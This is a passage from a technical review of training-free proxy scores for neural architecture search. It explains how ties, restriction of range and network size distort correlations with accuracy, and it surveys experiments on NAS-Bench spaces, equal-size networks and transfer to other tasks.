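where P and Q are the numbers of correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs, and T and U are the numbers of pairs tied only in the score or only in accuracy. If parameter count orders the same 85% of between-group pairs correctly and ties all the others, its correlation is 0.6125 / √0.875 ≈ 0.65. The coin-flipping score gets 0.61. Neither can separate candidates of equal size, so the difference of 0.04 comes entirely from the treatment of ties.

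The same arithmetic applies to medical risk models. Their usual measure is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who has the event first. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prove that the overall index is a weighted average of the indices for every pairing of groups, including each group with itself. Conversely, *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that a model can order patients well inside every group and still do poorly overall, because its scores are inconsistent between groups. A low overall correlation therefore does not prove that a score is useless among similar candidates.

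One way to study similar candidates directly is to count only the pairs that are close in size. Zhu, Zhao and Lu (2026) did this in *Neural Spectral Capacity* for text models within 10% of each other in size, and found that parameter count had a Kendall correlation of just 0.082. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed cutoff by choosing one patient and weighting every pair by how closely both of its members resemble that patient. Repeating this for each patient shows where a model orders cases well and where it may do no better than chance. If all the weights are equal, the result is the ordinary overall figure.

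### Restriction of range

Correlations also fall when the candidates have similar scores, even if the score is equally informative everywhere. Suppose accuracy rises linearly with the score, with the same scatter around the line throughout. If we keep only candidates from a narrow range of scores, the slope and the scatter stay the same, but the score accounts for less of the variation in accuracy.

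Let R be the correlation over all candidates, and let u be the standard deviation of the score in the narrow set divided by its standard deviation in the full set. With the variance of accuracy set to 1, the score accounts for R² of it in the full set and for R²u² in the narrow set. The scatter contributes 1 − R² in both. The correlation in the narrow set is therefore

r = R u / √(1 − R² + R²u²).

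For R = 0.80 and u = 0.30, this gives 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576) ≈ 0.37.

Psychologists usually apply the formula in the other direction, to estimate R from a selected group, and name it after Robert L. Thorndike. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, a report on the selection of American aircrew during the Second World War, credits the solution to a 1903 paper by Karl Pearson. The report describes an experiment in which 1,036 men entered pilot training regardless of their test results. Among all of them, the combined test score correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 who would have met the standards used at the end of the war, the correlation was 0.18. For a test of mechanical principles, it fell from 0.44 to 0.03. Thorndike warns that the figures for such a small group are unstable, but the combined score was clearly more useful for choosing among all applicants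 than among the best ones.

The formula is exact when the relationship is a straight line, the scatter is constant, and selection depends on the score alone. *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman, 1983) tested it on the school test results of 913 children. The data broke the first two conditions, and selection usually depended on a second test as well, which broke the third. The estimates of the full correlation were off by at most 14% when 90% of the children were selected, but some were off by 37% when 70% were selected. The estimate was usually still better than the uncorrected correlation, except where the curve steepened and the scatter shrank at high scores.

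Network accuracies may also violate the conditions. More than half of the networks in NAS-Bench-101 lie between 90% and 94.3%, which leaves little room for accuracy to keep rising with the score. If the line flattens near the top and the scatter stays the same, the correlation among high-scoring networks will be lower than the formula predicts.

Restriction of range can weaken a positive correlation, but when the conditions hold it cannot make the correlation zero or negative, so a fall to zero would need another explanation. If the spread of scores shrinks to 30% of its original value, we should expect a correlation of 0.80 to fall to 0.37. That fall is not evidence that the score merely tracks size.

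### Holding size constant

Choosing networks of equal size is selection on size, and it narrows the range of scores only indirectly. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that in employment and education, too, selection is almost always indirect, although the formula for direct selection is by far the most widely used. For networks of equal size, the appropriate tool is partial correlation. One fits a straight line that predicts the score from size and another that predicts the goal from size, and then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With s for the score, y for the goal and z for size, the result is

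r_sy·z = (r_sy − r_sz r_yz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose the correlation is 0.73 between score and goal, 0.90 between score and size, and 0.75 between size and goal. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 between score and goal. Subtracting this from 0.73 leaves 0.055, and dividing by √(0.19 × 0.4375) ≈ 0.288 gives a partial correlation of about 0.19 between score and goal with size held fixed.

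Thorndike's report also gives a formula for selection on a third variable, which covers cases between a full range of sizes and a single size. If the standard deviation of size shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, one multiplies each of r_sz r_yz, r_sz² and r_yz² in the expression above by 1 − u². For the same three correlations, this gives the following values.

| Remaining spread of sizes | Correlation of score and goal | Correlation of size and goal |
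|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 0.19 | undefined |

Over the full range, this score looks slightly worse than parameter count. It does better only when the spread in candidate size is less than 30% of the original, and even then it is weak.

Small errors in the three correlations can change the partial correlation a lot. If the correlation between size and goal were 0.70 instead of 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.32, and if it were 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.04. A published correlation between score and accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the two relate among equal-sized networks, unless the other two correlations come from the same set of networks.

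Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of size. If accuracy rises steeply among small networks and then levels off, part of the effect of size remains in the residuals and may look like information from the score. In general, the partial correlation is also a kind of average over sizes, so the correlation at a particular size may differ from it. The two are equal at every size if size, score and accuracy jointly follow a normal distribution.

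*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) shows how much the straight-line assumption can matter. It relates the accuracy of 15 image networks, in three designs with 18, 50 and 101 layers, to the number of phase transitions during their training. On CIFAR-100, the partial correlation was -0.687 when the control for depth assumed a straight-line effect. It was -0.259, and no longer statistically significant, when the three designs were treated as separate categories. Categories are the stricter control because they remove every difference between the group averages. This is equivalent to computing a within-group correlation, as Tu and colleagues show for the Spearman version. But 15 networks are too few to establish a correlation this small, so the signal may be weak or absent.

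Some measures still correlate well with accuracy after controlling for model size, but the strength of that correlation can depend heavily on the dataset. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) examines the intrinsic dimension of trained image models, roughly the number of independent directions in which their internal representations vary. Across 255 models, its partial Spearman correlation with accuracy, controlling for the logarithm of parameter count, was -0.669 on ImageNet, -0.434 on CIFAR-100, and -0.019 on Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs.

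### Candidate sets with many bad members

Suppose half of the candidates are plainly bad, and a score ranks them all below the good ones but orders the candidates within each half at random. Half of all pairs then contain one good and one bad candidate. The score orders all of these pairs correctly and gets half of the rest right on average, so Kendall's correlation is 0.50. Spearman's is 0.75, because 75% of the variance in ranks lies between the two halves. Both figures would look respectable for a training-free proxy, even though the score is no better than chance at ranking two good candidates.

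If a fraction p of the candidates is bad, the same reasoning gives 2p(1 − p) for Kendall's correlation and 3p(1 − p) for Spearman's. With 10% bad candidates, Kendall's is only 0.18 and Spearman's only 0.27. Linear correlation can be far higher, because it also depends on how bad the bad candidates are. Suppose the good networks average 92% accuracy and a score of 10, the bad ones average 10% accuracy and a score of 0, and the standard deviations within both groups are one percentage point of accuracy and one unit of score. The linear correlation is then about 0.95. Search spaces contain networks this bad. In NAS-Bench-201, for instance, a cell may have no connection between its input and its output, so no information about the image passes through it.

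A user who only wants to discard bad candidates and train the rest does not need the score to separate similar ones. In the example with equal halves, dropping the lower half by score removes no good candidate and halves the training, so the high correlation fairly reflects how useful the score is for this purpose. For a user who wants the single best network, top-K precision is more informative. The top 10% by score is a random draw from the good half, so only 20% of it belongs in the true top 10%, twice the share expected by chance. Krishnakumar and colleagues also suggest that precision may be more useful than Spearman's correlation for architecture search, where the aim is to find the best designs.

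Discarding candidates by proxy score does harm if it removes the best ones. Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, combine proxies with a model that learns to predict accuracy from the networks trained so far. They warn that if proxy scores alone decide which networks to train first, the model learns from only a narrow part of the search space and cannot correct the proxies' errors. They therefore take half of the first networks from the top 30% by combined proxy score and half from the whole space, so that the model can learn where the proxies are wrong.

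Removing the bad candidates and recomputing the correlation tests whether they are inflating it. Some decline is normal, because removing the least accurate networks narrows the range of accuracy. If accuracies are normally distributed and the score is equally informative at every level of accuracy, removing the less accurate half would lower a linear correlation of 0.75 to about 0.56. In the example with equal halves, the correlation would fall to zero.

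## Experiments on candidates of equal size or nearly equal structure

Only direct tests can show whether a score separates similar candidates. Researchers compare networks with the same parameter count, or change one operation in a network and check whether the score and the accuracy move in the same direction. They also run tests on only the most accurate networks in a search space, since a search has to tell these apart.

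### Networks with equal parameter counts

Yang and colleagues tested three training-free scores: NASWOT, the condition number of the neural tangent kernel, and a count of linear regions. They estimated this count from the number of different on–off patterns that a batch of images produces. They also tested parameter count and AngleLoss, their own score, which needs a short training run. They first drew 100 networks of mixed sizes at a time from NAS-Bench-201 and averaged the accuracy of each score's picks over five draws.

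| Score | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Reduced ImageNet (%) | Kendall correlation with parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 93.21 | 70.15 | 41.58 | 1.00 |
| NASWOT | 92.65 | 69.28 | 43.33 | 0.56 |
| Linear regions | 92.30 | 66.23 | 43.12 | 0.39 |
| Kernel condition number | 91.94 | 66.63 | 41.38 | 0.30 |
| AngleLoss | 84.65 | 58.06 | 28.08 | 0.07 |

NASWOT was the best of the three training-free scores on all three datasets, and it correlated most closely with parameter count. Parameter count did better than NASWOT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

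Yang and colleagues then drew the 100 networks from a group with a single parameter count, and repeated this for eight groups. Because they share a parameter count, all the networks in a group have the same number of convolutions of each kind. They differ in where the convolutions are placed and in what fills the remaining connections.

| Parameters (millions) | 3×3 convolutions | 1×1 convolutions | Connections without weights | Networks |
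|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,620 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 540 |
| 0.59 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1,620 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 810 |
| 0.64 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 180 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 540 |
| 0.86 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 180 |
| 1.05 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 135 |

(The paper prints 1,602 for the two largest groups, which looks like a slip for 1,620.)

With size fixed, NASWOT went from best to worst, and its picks were less accurate than networks chosen at random. In NAS-Bench-201, each convolution comes with one layer of ReLU units, so all the networks in a group have the same number of units and the size term in NASWOT's formula, B · log N_A, is constant. Within a group, NASWOT therefore ranks networks only by how differently they respond to different images. Selecting for this property gave worse networks than choosing at random, even though it is the property NASWOT was designed to measure.

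The preference for small receptive fields that Ning and colleagues found may be the reason. Cells in a group each have a fixed number of 1×1 convolutions, but a cell can have a small receptive field if its convolutions sit side by side instead of in a chain.

Networks with equal parameter counts can also have very different structures. Suppose a cell has four 3×3 convolutions, but only one of them lies on a path to the output. It has 1.05 million parameters, the same as a cell in which all four convolutions contribute. Some differences between networks of equal size are therefore easy to see in the design, which makes it more surprising when a proxy does worse than random choice among them.

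The experiment picked one network out of 100, so it tested only the top of each ranking. A score could order most of a group correctly and still do badly. The smallest group had only 135 networks, so any two draws of 100 share about 74 networks on average, and the five repetitions are far from independent. Yang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were proposing AngleLoss as a rival to the training-free scores.

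AngleLoss did better than the training-free scores in all eight groups on all three datasets, usually by more than one percentage point. To compute it, Yang and colleagues train each network for 50 steps on 100 images. They rank the networks by training loss and by the angle between the final layer's weights before and after training, with lower values ranking better on both, and add the two ranks. This takes about 4.4 seconds per network, compared with 0.5 for NASWOT.

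On networks of mixed sizes, however, AngleLoss performed far worse than the other scores. It often picked trivial cells made up mostly of skip connections, pooling and missing connections. Yang and colleagues suspect that the earlier layers of such a network learn nothing useful, so training pushes the final layer in random directions and its weights hardly turn. AngleLoss then rewards the small angle. Its weakness is thus the opposite of NASWOT's, since it can separate networks of equal size but cannot recognise networks that are far too small.

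Yang and colleagues also fully trained 50 networks of mixed sizes and 50 of equal size, and directly measured how two versions of the angle correlated with accuracy. The angle of the feature layers (all the layers before the final one) had a Kendall correlation of 0.37 with accuracy across mixed sizes and -0.09 at equal size. For the final layer, where a smaller angle is better, the correlation was -0.50 across mixed sizes and -0.25 at equal size. Kendall's correlation between two unrelated rankings of 50 networks has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so -0.09 is indistinguishable from zero, while -0.25 is probably a real relationship. Two measurements of the same kind from the same training runs can thus depend on size to very different degrees.

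### Changing one operation

Ning and colleagues changed one operation at a time in cells from the DARTS space and compared the effect on true accuracy with the effect on a one-shot estimate, using 23,476 pairs of networks. The largest errors came from replacing a skip connection with a 5×5 dilated convolution, which spaces out its weights to cover a wider area.

| Networks | Pairs | True accuracy rose | Estimated accuracy rose | Estimated loss fell |
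|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 2,336 | 39.0% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Largest fifth by parameter count | 569 | 15.3% | 92.3% | 82.4% |

Given these percentages, the estimated accuracy moved in the right direction in at most 39.0% + 5.1% = 44.1% of all pairs, even if every true rise coincided with an estimated rise. Among the largest networks, the limit is 15.3% + 7.7% = 23.0%. Over the whole set of networks, the same kind of estimate had a Kendall correlation of 0.381 with accuracy after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), so it ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. An estimator that is clearly better than chance overall can therefore be much worse than chance for one particular kind of change.

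Whenever Ning and colleagues replaced an operation without weights with one that has weights, the estimated accuracy rose in more than three quarters of the pairs. In the largest networks, however, replacing a skip connection, which has no weights, with any convolution lowered true accuracy more often than it raised it. The estimator therefore tends to overrate the candidate with more weights, even at sizes where extra weights no longer help.

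Many of the accuracies in this space are predictions, so the figures for true accuracy contain some error. But random errors would pull the share of rises towards 50%, so they could not produce a figure as low as 15.3%.

The problem is less severe in NAS-Bench-201. There, Ning and colleagues compared 18,750 pairs for each of the ten possible swaps between two operations. The one-shot estimates were slightly too high for average pooling and slightly too low for 3×3 convolutions, but otherwise followed the true changes fairly well.

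A further experiment in the DARTS space shows that extra precision can make a ranking worse. Ning and colleagues first estimated accuracy from a single batch of 128 validation images, which left many networks tied. They then used ten batches to break the ties. When the supernet had trained for 200 epochs, the new order within the tied groups was more often negatively than positively correlated with true accuracy, and the overall ranking got worse. After 1,000 epochs, breaking the ties improved the ranking.

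No comparable study has tested training-free scores on thousands of single edits. The closest evidence is the pair of NAS-Bench-201 cells in which adding a skip connection raised accuracy but sharply lowered the SNIP score.

### Finding the best networks

Many scores identify bad networks better than good ones. Ning and colleagues measured top-K precision for the top 5% and its equivalent for the bottom 5%. Random choice would give 5% in every precision column below. The one-shot estimates come from supernets trained for 1,000 epochs.

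| Score | Kendall, NAS-Bench-201 | Top 5% | Bottom 5% | Kendall, NAS-Bench-301 | Top 5% | Bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASWOT | 0.611 | 15.8% | 79.9% | 0.539 | 29.6% | 35.7% |
| jacob_cov | 0.608 | 8.7% | 73.4% | 0.230 | 4.1% | 20.1% |
| Parameter count | 0.606 | 28.2% | 55.1% | 0.515 | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| SynFlow | 0.573 | 32.5% | 48.9% | 0.201 | 2.0% | 26.5% |
| One-shot estimate | 0.766 | 53.3% | 88.2% | 0.515 | 33.0% | 39.5% |

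On NAS-Bench-201, almost three quarters of the networks that jacob_cov placed in the bottom 5% belonged there, but fewer than a tenth of those it placed in the top 5% did. Much of its high Kendall correlation must come from separating bad networks from the rest. NASWOT showed the opposite pattern in part of NAS-Bench-101, with a precision of 25.2% at the top and 14.4% at the bottom.

On NAS-Bench-301, jacob_cov's Kendall correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.23 and SynFlow's from 0.57 to 0.20, and both did worse than random choice at picking the top 5%. Accuracies lie closer together in this space, which makes ranking harder for any score. But parameter count's correlation fell only from 0.61 to 0.52 on the same networks, so the narrower range of accuracies cannot explain the whole drop. The two spaces also differ in their operations and cell depth, and comparing them cannot separate these causes.

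Li and colleagues recomputed the correlations for only the most accurate 5% of networks, one search space at a time. On NAS-Bench-201, the correlations fell substantially for every score except Zen-score. In the space where only layer widths vary, most scores, including parameter count and FLOPs, lost much of their correlation.

Restriction of range accounts for some of this loss. If accuracies are normally distributed, a score that is equally informative at every accuracy level and has a correlation of 0.75 overall would have a correlation of about 0.39 within the top 5% of networks. It would still be much less useful for choosing among those networks.

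Li and colleagues also found correlations above 0.9 within familiar families of networks. For ResNets and their wider variants, SNIP, Zen-score, parameter count and FLOPs all reached this level. Networks in these families have similar designs but different sizes, so the result does not conflict with the proxies' failures on networks of equal size.

Two studies from 2026 tested scores by using them to select networks. Touayouch and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring NAS-Bench-201 networks for a given score and counted how many of the true top 100 they contained. Of the 13 scores they considered, NASWOT had the highest Spearman correlation with CIFAR-10 accuracy (0.775), but its 200 networks included none of the top 100. A random selection of 200 would include 1.3 of them on average and none about 28% of the time, so NASWOT did no better than chance here. SynFlow's 200 networks contained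 22 of the top 100, including the best network. On CIFAR-100, the counts were 7 for NASWOT and 36 for SynFlow.

In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took samples of 3,000 networks from the same space and looked up the accuracy of the network that each score ranked highest. The table shows averages over five samples. ZiCo measures how stable a network's gradients are, AZ-NAS combines four separate measures, and MeCo uses correlations between a network's internal responses. SWAP is SWAP-Score with its size correction.

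| Score | Spearman, CIFAR-10 | Pick, CIFAR-10 (%) | Pick, CIFAR-100 (%) | Pick, reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.614 | 89.54 | 62.41 | 20.81 |
| NASWOT | 0.742 | 92.05 | 68.74 | 42.58 |
| Parameter count | 0.753 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| ZiCo | 0.783 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| SWAP | 0.882 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.913 | 93.60 | 69.99 | 44.90 |
| MeCo | 0.915 | 93.12 | 69.42 | 42.22 |
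| Best network | – | 94.33 | 73.37 | 47.25 |

On CIFAR-10, AZ-NAS correlates with accuracy far more strongly than parameter count does, but the networks it selected were no more accurate. They were more accurate only on the reduced ImageNet. The results for ZiCo, SWAP and parameter count, including the standard deviations, match to two decimals on all three datasets, so the three scores almost certainly selected the same networks. They rank the space as a whole differently but agree at the very top, where the ranking depends on size.

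Judging a proxy by a single pick is unreliable, because the result depends on one network per sample. For SynFlow on CIFAR-100, Yang, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.47%, with a standard deviation of 2.52 points, while Li and colleagues, who searched the whole space, report 62.22%. The two studies' results are much closer for parameter count, at 70.73% and 71.11%.

### Noise in scores and in training

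Training-free scores depend on random starting weights and usually on a random batch of images, so recomputing them may swap the ranks of two similar networks. Researchers usually guard against this by averaging several evaluations.

*Variation Matters* (Rumiantsev and Coates, 2025) proposes a statistical test for choosing between two networks. The test scores each network ten times, with new weights and new images each time, and compares all 100 pairings of one network's scores with the other's. A network is preferred only if it wins about 73 or more pairings, which would rarely happen by chance. Otherwise the two are treated as tied and the choice is arbitrary.

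In random search, this raised the accuracy of the selected networks by 0.49 percentage points on average, compared with averaging the ten scores. The experiments covered three scores, eight combinations of search space and task, and samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 networks. But in one of the experiments on shuffled images, accuracy dropped from 90.58% to 85.33%.

Noise in the scores is probably not the main reason for poor choices. If it were, the noisiest scores should have gained the most from the test, but Rumiantsev and Coates saw no clear difference between noisy and stable ones. SynFlow, whose value varies only with the starting weights, did not benefit consistently. In most cases, scores varied relatively less for accurate networks than for inaccurate ones. Ning and colleagues found little variation between batches, and using more data did not improve the rankings. Repeating the evaluation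 can remove random error, but it does not change which properties a score rewards.

Noise in training also limits how well any score can rank networks, because no score can predict which of two designs will do better in a single run if they are equally accurate on average. This matters most among the best networks. Judging by the repeated runs of Dong, Liu and colleagues, even a score that predicted average accuracy perfectly would have a Kendall correlation of only about 0.70 to 0.77 with a single-run ranking of the top 20%.

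Many of the differences are probably real nonetheless. AngleLoss could not have beaten the other scores in all eight equal-size groups if the networks in each group differed only by chance. In the one-operation experiment, accuracy would have risen in about half of the pairs if the paired networks were equally accurate, but it rose in only 15.3% of the pairs of large networks. If chance alone determined the ranking of the top 20%, the correlation between runs would be near zero, far below the values that Dong, Liu and colleagues found.

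The case is weaker for the very best networks on CIFAR-10, where Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the leading picks as tied within noise. Their standard deviations, about 0.17 points for parameter count, reflect which 3,000 candidates were chosen and do not directly measure variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the pick by parameter count was 2.6 points below the best network, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.20, so a tie is implausible. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because part of the top network's lead usually comes from a lucky training run.

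### Proxies as a coarse filter

Despite these results, a proxy may still be useful for shortening the list of candidates before training begins. Touayouch and colleagues take this view and call a well-chosen proxy a strong starting point but not a substitute for search. In their experiments, training SynFlow's top 200 networks found far more of the 100 best CIFAR-10 networks than training a random 200, which found 1.4 on average. It also found more than local search with the same number of training runs, which found 17.3. Two methods that learn from the networks they have already trained found about 35.

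A filter mainly needs to keep at least one excellent network. Ning and colleagues tested this by recording the true rank of the best network in each score's top 5%. For parameter count, that network was at or very near the top of the space on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, and in the top 0.6% on NAS-Bench-301. SynFlow also kept one of the best networks on NAS-Bench-201, but on NAS-Bench-301 the best one it kept ranked 3% from the top. The worst case was SNIP on the reduced ImageNet, where the best network it kept ranked 44.6% of the way down the list. A score can therefore fail even as a coarse filter, and an overall correlation of 0.46, as SNIP had there, is little indication that it will.

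Poor ranking also does less harm in some search spaces than in others. Ning and colleagues found that the least accurate network in the one-shot estimator's top 5% reached 93.27% accuracy on NAS-Bench-301, compared with 91.91% on NAS-Bench-201, even though the estimator ranked networks less well on NAS-Bench-301. Nearly all the candidates in NAS-Bench-301 are good, so a mistaken choice loses little accuracy.

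The reply is less convincing as a defence of elaborate scores, because parameter count filters about as well as most of them. Filtering also leaves many candidates to choose between. The top 5% of NAS-Bench-201 contains 781 networks, and training them all on CIFAR-10 would take about 550 GPU hours. In a space of 10^18 designs, the top 5% contains 5 × 10^16, so a user can train only a tiny sample and needs some other way to choose it.

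Yang, Wang and colleagues use brief training for this second step. They combine five proxies into an initial ranking, then train 1,000 networks from all parts of it for 30 epochs instead of the full 200. They use these early results to learn where the initial ranking is wrong and correct it for the whole space. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of the selected network from 71.09% to 73.32%, close to that of the best network in the samples. The extra training amounts to about 1% of what training every network fully would require.

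Coarse filtering with a score that tracks size helps least when the user has already fixed the size. For example, a phone's memory limit may rule out every large network. If the user then considers only designs close to that limit, the candidates differ little in size, and the score has little to filter on. If the user also considers smaller designs, the score can still discard some of them, but it will mostly favour the designs that just fit, and the user must choose among those with another method.

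## Studies that score the same networks on different tasks

The experiments on networks of equal size kept the task fixed and varied the candidates. Researchers have also trained the same networks on several tasks to check whether a score that ranks them well on one task still does so on another. Parameter count is a useful reference in these studies because it doesn't depend on the task, so if its correlation with accuracy falls, the networks' accuracy ranking must have changed.

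### The limit on a single ranking

A score that does not depend on the data, such as parameter count or SynFlow, whose only input is a set of ones, gives one ranking for all tasks. Relying on such a score alone assumes that some designs are good at nearly everything. If the true rankings on two tasks differ, a single ranking must be wrong on at least one of them, and how wrong depends on the correlation r between the two.

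Let s be the networks' ranks by score, and let y₁ and y₂ be their ranks by accuracy on the two tasks, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Spearman's correlation between two such lists is the average of their products, so

corr(s, y₁) + corr(s, y₂) = average of s · (y₁ + y₂).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the standard deviation of s times the standard deviation of y₁ + y₂. The standard deviation of s is 1, and the variance of y₁ + y₂ is 1 + 1 + 2r. The two correlations therefore add up to at most √(2 + 2r), and the lower one is at most half of that:

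lower correlation ≤ √((1 + r) / 2).

If the true rankings on two tasks are uncorrelated (r = 0), no single ranking can have a correlation above √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with both. If r = -0.5, the limit is 0.50. The limit hardly matters for similar tasks, since it is about 0.95 when r = 0.8.

Only the best compromise between the two tasks reaches these values. A score that ranks the networks perfectly on one task has a correlation of exactly r with the true ranking on the other. Adding tasks lowers the limit. For k tasks whose true rankings have an average correlation of r, the limit is √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k), which gives 0.50 for four unrelated tasks.

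A score that ranks networks the same way for two tasks gets a pair wrong on one of them whenever the tasks order that pair differently. If the tasks' true rankings have a Kendall correlation of τ, they disagree on (1 − τ)/2 of all pairs, so the score's error rates on the two tasks add up to at least that much. The lower of its Kendall correlations with the two true rankings is therefore at most (1 + τ)/2, or 0.50 for unrelated tasks (τ = 0).

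### Scores that use images but hardly depend on them

Most training-free scores use images, so the limit doesn't necessarily apply to them. But they usually use a single batch, and Ning and colleagues found that most of them rank networks in much the same order whether that batch is real images or random noise.

Even a modest dependence on the data could raise the limit considerably. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, which is 0° for identical rankings and 90° for unrelated ones. The limit for a fixed ranking is the cosine of half the angle between the two tasks, so for unrelated tasks it is the cosine of 45°. If the score's own ranking changes between tasks, one subtracts the angle of that change before halving. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.90 are about 26° apart, so the limit for unrelated tasks becomes the cosine of 32°, or about 0.85. The score improves only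 if its ranking shifts in favour of the networks that are better on the new task, and other changes can make it worse.

Most scores get worse when the networks are trained a little first, even though the weights then carry information about the task. In the 2022 ICLR Blog Track study, White, Khodak and colleagues recomputed several scores on NAS-Bench-201 after each epoch of training on CIFAR-10. After one epoch, the correlation with final accuracy fell from 0.69 to -0.02 for jacob_cov and from 0.63 to -0.41 for GraSP, which estimates how deleting each weight would change the gradient norm. SynFlow stayed fairly stable. Ning and colleagues saw similar drops when they computed gradient-based scores with weights from a trained supernet, and they suggest that the gradients in a trained network are too small to rank designs.

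### The same networks on new images

White, Khodak and colleagues drew 1,000 networks from NAS-Bench-201 and trained them on two further datasets, using the benchmark's original training recipe. The first, spherical CIFAR-100, consists of CIFAR-100 photographs projected onto a hemisphere with random rotations. The second, synthetic CIFAR-10, consists of images of random noise. Its designers labelled each image according to which of ten untrained networks responded to it most strongly.

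The table shows Spearman correlations with accuracy. Fisher is a score that adds up gradients with respect to a network's activations.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Spherical CIFAR-100 | Synthetic CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| jacob_cov | 0.72 | -0.25 | 0.20 |
| FLOPs | 0.71 | 0.02 | -0.07 |
| SNIP | 0.68 | 0.01 | -0.32 |
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.01 | -0.31 |
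| GraSP | 0.63 | 0.03 | -0.26 |
| Fisher | 0.61 | 0.07 | -0.43 |

All eight scores had correlations above 0.6 on CIFAR-100, and none exceeded 0.20 on either of the new datasets. The scores that use real images fell as far as SynFlow and parameter count, which don't, and four of them had negative correlations on the synthetic images.

Training noise cannot explain the negative correlations. With 1,000 networks, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so -0.43 for Fisher and -0.25 for jacob_cov are far outside what chance would produce. The networks do differ systematically in accuracy on the new datasets, but these scores tend to rank the more accurate ones lower.

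The failure may have been avoidable. Parameter count is about 43° from the accuracy ranking on CIFAR-100 and 90° from the accuracy ranking on the spherical version. The two accuracy rankings must therefore be between 47° and 133° apart, which corresponds to correlations from 0.68 down to -0.68. If the true correlation is near 0.68, a single fixed ranking could have a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy on both datasets. The published correlations don't determine the true value, so it is unclear how much of SynFlow's loss comes from having only one ranking and how much from having a poor one.

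The same study covers 1,000 networks from the DARTS space on five datasets. These include versions of CIFAR; NinaPro, in which the network classifies electrical signals from muscles; and Darcy Flow, in which it approximates the solutions of a differential equation. Parameter count's correlation ranged from -0.24 to 0.56 and SynFlow's from -0.40 to 0.39. The -0.24 was on spherical CIFAR-100, where larger DARTS networks tended to be less accurate. Fisher did best on that dataset, at 0.50, but reached only 0.07 on the same images in NAS-Bench-201.

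### The same photographs with a different goal

TransNAS-Bench-101 tests networks on different tasks using the same photographs. White, Khodak and colleagues scored 100 of its cell-level networks on four tasks: scene classification, object classification, unscrambling images (jigsaw) and reconstructing them (autoencoding).

| Score | Scene classification | Object classification | Jigsaw | Autoencoding |
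|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.49 | -0.09 |
| Fisher | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| FLOPs | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| SNIP | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| jacob_cov | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 | -0.16 |

Parameter count predicts performance well on scene classification but hardly at all on autoencoding. SynFlow's figure for autoencoding calls for some caution because Krishnakumar and colleagues found that SynFlow returns a score of zero on some of the non-classification tasks in TransNAS-Bench-101. This fault cannot affect parameter count, whose figure also drops sharply on autoencoding. With only 100 networks, the values near zero cannot be distinguished from zero.

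Fisher seems to be the exception, since it still has a correlation of 0.56, but its lead is doubtful. Yang, Wang and colleagues list correlations for all 4,096 cell-level networks, and there Fisher reaches only 0.44 on object classification and 0.30 on the jigsaw task. The object classification figure is far below the 0.80 from the sample of 100. Sampling error alone can't explain so large a gap, so the two implementations probably differ. Parameter count's correlation on object classification changes much less, from 0.56 in the sample to 0.45 across all 4,096. Krishnakumar and colleagues also report that scores did poorly on average on autoencoding. There is therefore better evidence that the size scores collapse than that Fisher holds up.

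Across the 12 combinations of search space and task in the ICLR Blog Track study, FLOP count had the best average rank of the eight scores, at 4.0, and jacob_cov had the worst, at 5.5. A random order would give every score an average of 4.5, so none was reliably ahead of the others.

### The comparison across 28 benchmarks

Krishnakumar and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 13 scores and 28 benchmarks (combinations of a search space and a task). They computed each score's Spearman correlation with accuracy on up to 1,000 random networks per benchmark. NASWOT and FLOP count had the highest correlations overall. Almost every score, including SNIP and GraSP, did well on the three standard NAS-Bench-201 tasks. On the other benchmarks, SNIP and GraSP did worse on average than parameter count and FLOP count. The scores did poorly on autoencoding and on predicting the layout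 of a room from a photograph.

Since NAS-Bench-201 is where most new scores first prove themselves, their published results probably overstate how well they work elsewhere.

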